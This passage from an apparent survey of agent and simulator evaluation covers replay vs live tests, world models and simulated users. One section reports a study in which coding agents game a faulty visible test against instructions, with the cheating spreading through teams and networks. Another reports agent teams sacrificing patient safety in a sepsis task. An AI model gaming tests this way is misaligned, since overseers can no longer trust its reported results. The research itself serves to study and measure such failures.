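*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger disagreement between recorded and live tests in a comparison of six models for operating phones. One model matched the recorded action in 56.7 percent of steps but completed 13 percent of tasks on AndroidWorld, a live benchmark, while another matched 54.5 percent of steps and completed 52 percent of tasks. The recorded and live tasks were different, which may explain part of the disagreement. Qu and colleagues also tried a compromise that uses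 recordings but keeps the model's own reasoning in the history whenever its action matched the person's. Scores on this test correlated better with live success than ordinary step scores did, although the researchers don't consider it a substitute for live testing.

*OpenCUA* (2025), by contrast, found a clear positive relationship between step scores on 100 recorded desktop tasks and success in a live environment. Both findings can be right, because step scores may separate weak models from strong ones but be of little use for comparing models with similar scores. Recorded and live scores can also differ in level. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same models consistently completed more tasks live than on recordings, where a single mismatch fails the task. The paper attributes the difference to the models' freedom to explore and recover from errors in a live environment.

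Some researchers still choose recordings for practical reasons. According to *PersonalAlign* (2026), many everyday phone apps can't run on emulators because of privacy and security restrictions, so a live test needs real phones, and someone has to inspect each run by hand.

### Forking a live run

Developers can also try to test one agent with recordings of another. Many services use a router, a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. For single questions, developers can test a router by looking up each model's stored answers, because the next question doesn't depend on which model answered the last one. In a long agent task, this method is a form of replay, and it assumes that the recorded results would still apply if a different model had taken the earlier steps.

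Gonuguntla tested this assumption on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with a small model (Qwen3-4B) and a larger one (Qwen3-14B). One model worked on a bug until it finished or reached 50 steps. Gonuguntla then forked the run 30 and 70 percent of the way through. For each fork, a program repeated all the earlier commands in a fresh copy of the environment and restored the conversation. In one version, the other model took over. In a control version, the same model continued, to measure how much a run changes without a switch. Of the 11,702 repeated commands, all but one returned the same status code as before, so errors in rebuilding the environment can't explain the results.

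The experiment had about 900 rollouts. The table shows how much the rest of the original run changed, measured as the share of commands one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. The last two columns show the share of later steps that came before the first different command, where the recorded state was still correct.

| Switch and fork | Commands changed, same model | Commands changed, other model | Recorded states valid, same model | Recorded states valid, other model |
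|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large, early | 67% | 94% | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large, late | 49% | 75% | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small, early | 23% | 90% | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small, late | 16% | 61% | 86% | 39% |

Switching models changed 61 to 94 percent of later commands. Some would have changed anyway, and compared with the controls, the switch added 25 to 66 percentage points. After an early switch to the larger model, only 3 percent of the recorded states were still valid. About three quarters of early switches led to a different command at the first step, compared with 35 percent of the small model's controls and 6 percent of the large model's.

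The controls varied even though both models always chose the most likely next token, a setting that developers often expect to give identical results. The small model's runs diverged in more than 90 percent of control forks, and the large model's in about half. Gonuguntla thinks the likely reason is that the two models ran in different compressed number formats.

Gonuguntla tested whether replay also predicts the wrong result by using the new model's own complete run on the same bug as the prediction for the switched run. The prediction was right 97 to 100 percent of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. In five cases at least one of the two runs succeeded, and the prediction was wrong in all five. Three switched runs succeeded when they were predicted to fail, and two failed when they were predicted to succeed. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five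 cases.

Five forks that followed a switch also had a different outcome from the original run, while none of the 359 control forks did. Only three of these five are among the five wrong predictions. But the five changes involved only three bugs. If switched and control forks were equally likely to change the outcome for a bug, all three bugs would fall on the switched side by chance one time in eight.

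The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about actions than about outcomes. The models solved only 0 to 3 percent of the bugs in their original runs, and both were small models from the same family. The measure of valid states is also strict. It treats two commands that list the same files with different options as different, and then counts every later state as invalid, even if the files are identical. Gonuguntla does not claim to have shown that replay ranks routers wrongly. Showing that would require models that succeed more often.

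### When other agents are part of the environment

A live test of one agent includes the responses of websites and files to its actions, but other agents may also respond. Suppose nine agents each send a job to service A or service B. A can complete six jobs and B two, so the group can complete at most eight. If each agent independently chooses A with a probability of 75 percent, the group completes 7.4 jobs on average. If all nine instead react identically to the same signal, they all choose A 75 percent of the time, completing six jobs, and all choose B otherwise, completing two. The average is then five. Testing the agents one at a time would not distinguish these cases, because each agent chooses A 75 percent of the time in both.

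*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents either all received the same number or each received a different one. With two of the models tested, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly.

#### Cheating that spreads

Other agents can also change what an agent will do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

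Seven percent of the agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

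The teammate accounts for only part of the difference between 7 and 94 percent. The team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they received that sentence. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, cheating rose from 44 percent with none to 96 percent with one. The effect also depended on the model. Cheating by gpt-4.1 rose from 9 to 86 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

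Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, 11 percent of the other agents cheated in the next round and 30 percent three rounds later. Where planted honest agents posted warnings, the figure after three rounds was 12 percent. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But on a second problem, no agent followed the planted cheater in any of 3,055 submissions.

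An ordinary single-agent test would have missed most of this, but a better one could have caught part of it. Many of Vaid's experiments showed one agent at a time a fixed record containing a cheat, which is an open-loop test with a well-chosen input. Such a test can measure how readily an agent copies a cheat, but measuring how far the cheating spreads requires agents that respond to each other.

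#### Safety that nobody checks

Teams can also do worse than a single agent when no member breaks a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

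Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, which involved a trade-off between readership and misinformation in a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. These gaps could not have been predicted from a model's single-agent results or from its team results on another task.

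The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder handled one module, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviors reduced the single agents' average advantage from 24 points to 4. This is a statistical association, not an experimental result. The language model that labeled the behaviors had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels. The explanation fitted the recommender task less well.

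Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead who could change any file. This somewhat supports the explanation, although all the models came from one company.

#### One agent per user

The agents in these teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people but draw on the same resource. It used 77 scenarios in four environments to compare one coordinator serving everybody with a team of agents, one for each person, that could exchange messages. The table shows averages for two Claude models in three of the environments.

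| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline: same measure | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

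In the fourth environment, personal assistants edited a shared food order or travel booking. The coordinator honored one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The models could handle each request, so the failures came from combining them. In the computing environment, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Among the personal assistants, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the request had reached its context in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages than with them (81.0 versus 69.5 percent on comparable runs), because the agents could still read shared patient notes.

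The coordinator receives everyone's requests in one place, which agents acting for different people often can't do. The comparison therefore measures how much performance is lost when the requests are divided among agents, but it doesn't show that developers could always avoid that loss.

### Building a closed-loop test for agents

Evaluators need an environment they can reset to the same state before every run. Otherwise, if the first agent books a hotel room, that room may be unavailable to the second. Gan and colleagues reset their copies of the WebArena sites before each run for this reason. But there are only a few such copies, and real websites keep changing, so some tests should run on live sites. All the agents should be tested on those sites in the same period.

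As with imitators, the score should depend on the outcome, such as a booking for the right hotel and date. The agent shouldn't be able to see or edit the check, as it could in Vaid's problems. On live sites, a single final check often isn't enough. Pan and colleagues found that reaching the last milestone proved success in only 46 of their 104 test tasks. People need to check automatic judges, as they do in tests of reward models. In Xue and colleagues' tests, a judge based on GPT-4o marked 72 percent of Operator's tasks as successful, while people marked 61 percent. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) notes that a correct final state doesn't show how reliably the agent got there.

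Testing a change to an agent also requires control runs without the change. Paliskara and colleagues reran, without changes, personal-assistant episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed, and 45.5 percent succeeded. When only a lead agent could place the order, 47.4 percent succeeded, which would have looked like a successful repair without the control. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1 percent, a real improvement. For changes made partway through a run, control forks like Gonuguntla's serve the same purpose.

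If agents will work in a group, evaluators should test them in a group of about the same size and structure, with the same shared records, message delays and instructions. They should score the result for the whole group and for each user, and compare these scores with a single agent's on the same work. Some runs should include a planted agent that cheats or makes a false claim.

The effective sample size for such tests depends more on the number of groups than on the number of agents, because agents in a group influence each other. If outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, m agents in it provide about as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, four networks of 191 agents each, 764 in total, provide about as much information as 38 independent agents.

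Group tests also take a lot of compute. One pass through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios with Opus 5 teams processes about 3.4 billion tokens. Evaluators can avoid some of this by first testing agents individually on records that contain a cheat, a false claim or an unanswered request. Developers can then fix the agents that respond badly before a full group run.

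## Simulators as stand-ins for the environment

Most closed-loop tests in the earlier sections ran in a simulator, such as CARLA for driving or, for agents, WebArena's copies of websites. A simulator responds to the tested policy's actions, but it can respond wrongly, as nuPlan's simulated drivers did by being unrealistically passive. The result of a simulated test therefore depends on how well the simulator reproduces the situations the policy creates.

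### Accurate predictions and poor control

A *world model* is a simulator learned from recorded data. It takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. In model-based reinforcement learning, a controller uses the model to try out possible sequences of actions, carries out the start of the best one and then plans again. Developers usually train the model to assign a high probability to the recorded next states and check it on held-out recordings.

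Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether models that predict better also lead to better control. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running animal, and had a controller use each one. Models with higher likelihoods on an expert's runs tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear relationship between likelihood and reward when the models were scored on data covering the full range of states. In another experiment with the cart, the reward peaked and began to fall while the likelihood on held-out data was still improving.

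They then changed about 1 percent of one cart model's parameters, searching for values that lowered the reward but not the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, even though the likelihood improved slightly. The controller's plans with the original and altered models looked alike except around one moment, but that difference was enough to lower the reward.

The likelihood is an average over recorded states, so it gives little weight to a rare error at a critical moment and none to states that only the controller reaches. Because the controller searches for actions with high predicted rewards, it also tends to pick actions whose results the model overrates, much as best-of-n sampling picks answers that a reward model overrates. Lambert and colleagues call the general problem *objective mismatch*, because developers train the model for one objective and use it for another. Giving more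 weight to errors near an expert's path helped when data were scarce, but data too close to that path made control worse because the model lacked information about nearby states.

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a bound on how wrong a model's estimate of a policy can be. Let J(π) be the policy's expected total reward in the real environment and Ĵ(π) the same quantity in the model. Rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size, and a reward t steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the model's average error in the states visited by the policy that collected the data, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ a limit on how much the tested policy's action probabilities differ from that policy's in any state, both measured as KL divergences. Then

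$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_m}+2\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}\right).$$

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward can't exceed 100, but a model error of 0.0001 adds 140 to the bound, so the bound guarantees nothing. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ corresponds to T² in the bound for imitators. The term with $\varepsilon_\pi$ remains even if the model is perfect on the recorded policy's states, because a different policy can reach states that the data don't cover.

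Choosing a simulator by its prediction accuracy or image quality repeats the inference made in open-loop evaluation, but about the simulator instead of the policy. These metrics score the simulator on recordings, but in use it runs in a loop with a policy whose actions determine what it must predict next.

### A generated drive, step by step

In the simulator that *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes, a video model generates what the car's cameras see. A separate program, AlpaSim, keeps track of the scene. One turn of the loop works as follows:

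1. The driving policy receives the latest camera images and plans a path.
2. AlpaSim moves the simulated car along the path and updates the positions of other road users.
3. The simulator draws a simple sketch of the scene from the car's new position, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles and pedestrians.
4. The video model turns the sketch into realistic images, guided by a text description of the weather and light and by the images it has already generated.
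5. The policy receives the new images and plans again.

With four cameras, the model generates 16 frames at a time, which cover 0.53 seconds. AlpaSim fixes everyone's path for that period, so the policy can't react to anything until the period ends.

Errors can accumulate on both sides of this loop. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in the planner. Starting a plan slightly too fast hardly changes the score of the complete path, but the car carries out only the start of each plan before replanning, so it repeats the error every time. When the researchers trained a published planner on a score for complete paths, its open-loop score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but in a generated-video simulator its success rate fell from 82.2 to 78.1 percent and its collision rate rose from 4.4 to 12.2 percent.

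*HelloWorld* (2026), a report on another driving world model, points out that a small flaw in one set of the simulator's images becomes part of the input for the next. NVIDIA measured this growth in errors with the Fréchet video distance, which compares statistical features of generated and real video and is lower when they are more alike. Over a 20-second drive, the distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. If the car hits a pedestrian late in such a drive, the policy may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or the video model may have failed to draw one.

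Better images don't always make a better simulator, however. Zhu and colleagues also trained their planner in a simpler loop that updated only the car's own motion and kept the recorded images. The planner succeeded in 95.2 percent of generated-video tests, which matched training with generated video but took one nineteenth of the computation per rollout. The images change little during the first few seconds after a recorded frame, so most of the benefit came from exposing the planner to the effects of its own speed errors, although a longer drive would need new images.

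A simulator can also produce realistic images without making other traffic react to the car. OmniDreams can take the paths of other road users from a recording, and the test then has the same limits as any other replay. *HelloWorld* distinguishes interactive video generation from a validated driving loop, which also requires car dynamics, reactive traffic and measurements taken while the policy is driving.

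### Comparing driving simulators with the road

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a report by the Chinese carmaker, compares results from a generated-video simulator with road tests of the same six versions of Xiaomi's driving policy. The correlation was −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. Xiaomi doesn't explain the minus signs alongside these figures, but it states that the simulator and the road tests ranked the versions alike. The two scores probably run in opposite directions, for example if a higher simulator score means better driving and the road tests count dangerous events. If both counted dangerous events, the negative correlations would mean that the simulator tended to favor the worse versions.

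With only six versions, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the size of the correlations run from 0.24 to 0.99 and from 0.09 to 0.98. An exact match between the two rankings would be stronger evidence, since it would occur by chance only once in 720 times. But if each version was better than the last, anything that rises with the version number, such as the release date, would also rank them correctly. Xiaomi tested its own simulator with its own software, presented the two behaviors as examples, and reported the correlations without the underlying scores.

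NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with another simulator, NuRec, which reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from real recordings. It ran four policies through 501 scenes in each simulator, keeping the traffic, physics and starting conditions the same. The policies ranked in the same order in both simulators by total number of collisions and departures from the road.

This result is weaker than it may seem. The rankings of four policies would match by chance once in 24 times, and three of the policies were easy to rank because they were the same model with four, two and one cameras. The test counted an incident only if the car was within 4 meters of the recorded path. NVIDIA argues that NuRec is a good substitute for reality within that distance, but the two simulators' images are also most alike there. NuRec's images deteriorate quickly farther from the path. Because the simulators shared their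 traffic and physics, an error in either would have affected both simulators and gone unnoticed.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, reviewed 200 works on world models and compared their capabilities with those of traditional simulators. They conclude that world models can already replace traditional simulators for interaction and control in some settings. But world models can't guarantee that physical laws hold, and long runs are hard to reproduce. Only 6 of the 163 systems in the review let other software query the state of objects or physical parameters during a run. Evaluators need this information to score a test. AlpaSim tracks the position of every car, so it can calculate whether two cars touch. If a simulator produces only video, a judge has to decide from the images what happened.

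### Robot policies in generated video

In tests of robot policies, that judge is often a language model that can view images. *RoboWorld* (2026) used GPT-4o to score eight policies acting in closed loop in a world model. The scores correlated at 0.989 with the policies' results on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. The 95 percent confidence interval starts at 0.94, so this is much stronger evidence than Xiaomi's. Testing all eight policies took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

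*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar correlation of 0.983 for six policies from the same leaderboard. But its world model received only the first image and each policy's sequence of actions. The policies never chose an action based on a generated image, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have reacted to the model's errors.

Good agreement for one world model is also little evidence of good agreement for another. *BWM* (2026) evaluated the same five policies in six world models, whose correlations with a conventional simulator ranged from 0.483 to 0.986. In *Compression Forcing* (2026), one version of a world model ranked the weaker of two robot policies above the stronger, while two other versions ranked them correctly.

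A high correlation can hide errors among the best policies. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a world model used for comparison had a correlation of 0.91 with a conventional simulator across eight policies. The table shows the world model's results for the strongest three policies.

| Success in the conventional simulator | Success in the world model |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

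The best policy came last of the three. The correlation was still high because the eight policies' success rates covered a wide range, from 29.3 to 85.0 percent. PrimeSim's own world model ranked all eight correctly and was never off by more than 7 points.

### Language models in the role of customers

When an agent talks to people, those people are part of its environment. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, uses a language model to play a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order. The agent talks to the simulated customer and edits a database, which a program checks at the end.

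Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did. They tended to give all the relevant details at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return, and to stay polite when something went wrong. Four models trained specifically to imitate users made the agent less successful, probably because they followed the task instructions poorly.

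A simulated user that behaves more like a person does not necessarily give more accurate success rates. GPT-5.1 scored 71.5 out of 100 for resemblance to people, averaged over four measures of behavior, and GPT-4o scored 65.7. But the agent's success rate across tasks of varying difficulty differed from its rate with people by an average of 17.2 percentage points with GPT-5.1 and 9.6 with GPT-4o. Its success rates with separate groups of people differed by 8.1 points. This is another example of objective mismatch, in which the simulator is judged on conversation style rather than prediction accuracy. In a small experiment, instructing a simulated user to act more like a person increased the average difference in success rates from 18 to 29 points.

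The final database check also has problems. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the check marked as failed, and failed or only partly successful in 33 percent of those it marked as passed. Some of these disagreements may be the participants' mistakes, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent depending on which of four models played the customer. The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. With the American users, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and 39.0 percent of the time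 on tasks where its success rate with simulated users had been 60 percent.

Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. The researchers set the difficulty levels using five simulated runs per task, and an agent with a true success rate of 20 percent on a task has a 33 percent chance of failing all five. This sampling error doesn't affect the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so no single simulated success rate could be right for both.

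Simulated users can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They attributed 48.9 percent of the failures with simulated users to the agent alone, but only 24.5 percent of those with people. Users caused most of the failures with people, for example through a misunderstanding. An agent that confirmed details more carefully might prevent some of these failures, but developers relying on simulated tests would have less reason to build one.

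Both studies tested only one agent with real people, so they don't show whether simulated users rank agents correctly. A simulator that raised every agent's success rate by 14 points would not change the ranking, but a cooperative customer probably helps some agents more than others. Suppose agent A succeeds 80 percent of the time when the customer gives all the details at once and 75 percent when it has to ask for them, while agent B succeeds 85 and 50 percent of the time. If simulated users give all the details in 90 percent of conversations, B scores higher in simulation, with 81.5 percent to A's 79.5. If real people do so in 40 percent, A scores higher with them, with 77 percent to B's 64.

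In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025) had language models read a user's history and choose between two recommended lists on the user's behalf. They checked whether the choices were consistent, for example whether a model still preferred the same list when the order of the lists was reversed. They also compared the choices with scores calculated from logged behavior. This comparison can't detect a bias that the models share with the logs, and the simulated tastes don't change over time, unlike those in some simulations of recommender loops. The paper presents the method only as a way to choose candidates for live tests, which can need millions of users to detect small effects.

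### Validating a simulator

A simulator for comparing policies should rank them as the real environment does. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) makes this agreement the main criterion for robot world models and considers realistic images insufficient. Evaluators should report more than a correlation. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also uses the mean maximum rank violation. To compute it, evaluators find the largest difference in real success rate between each policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then average these differences over all policies. For the three policies in the table above, the differences are 6, 3 and 6 points, so the average is 5. If a developer also needs to know whether a policy is good enough, the simulated success rates must be close to the real ones.

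This comparison must use only policies that the developers did not use to tune the simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation. Results for a policy trained inside the simulator need particular caution. Xiaomi trained a driving policy in its world model and reports a collision rate of 0.4 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for the best existing planner it tested. But it measured both in new scenes of what appears to be the same simulator, so some of the improvement may come from exploiting the simulator's errors.

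Evaluators also need to check the simulator in the states that the tested policies reach. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong agreement with real robots on four tasks, but it drew the starting positions from the simulator's training data. For a harder check, evaluators could take states from the middle of the policies' own runs, especially after mistakes, recreate them with a real robot and compare what happens next with what the simulator predicts. For driving, they could do this on a closed track.

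Developers need to keep checking simulator results against real runs as policies improve. Better policies fail in rarer situations, for which the simulator has less data, and they differ less from one another. Comparing a policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time with one that succeeds 85 percent of the time takes about 900 real runs of each for an 80 percent chance of a statistically clear result. Few developers can do that many runs for every pair of policies, so they will often have to rely on the simulator for close comparisons, where they have checked it least.

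Evaluators can also combine simulated and real runs, as in the doubly robust estimate for logged data. They run the policy many times in the simulator, repeat some of those runs for real from the same starting states, and correct the simulated average by the average difference between the matched runs. Suppose the policy succeeds 80 percent of the time and the simulator gets the outcome right in 90 percent of matched runs, with its errors equally split between the two directions. The evaluators then need about three eighths fewer real runs for the same precision than they would without the simulator. A simulator that predicts individual outcomes less accurately reduces the number of real runs by less, even if its average is right.

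For simulated users, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. The evaluation report should then state whether the agents ranked the same with people as in simulation.

Simulators let evaluators start every policy from exactly the same state and repeat a failure to find its cause, neither of which is possible in ordinary traffic. They also let evaluators safely test how a car responds to events too dangerous to stage on a public road, such as falling rocks or an imminent collision. Recordings of such events are rare, so Xiaomi trained its world model partly on about 66,000 clips from simulation software and other video generators, along with about 12,000 from public sources. If the world model's prediction of a crash matches a conventional simulator's, the match may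 therefore only reflect the simulated clips in its training data. For these events, evaluators can test parts of the simulation against physical measurements, such as braking distances on a wet track, and treat a simulated crash as a reason to investigate. The absence of crashes in simulation is much weaker evidence that the car is safe.
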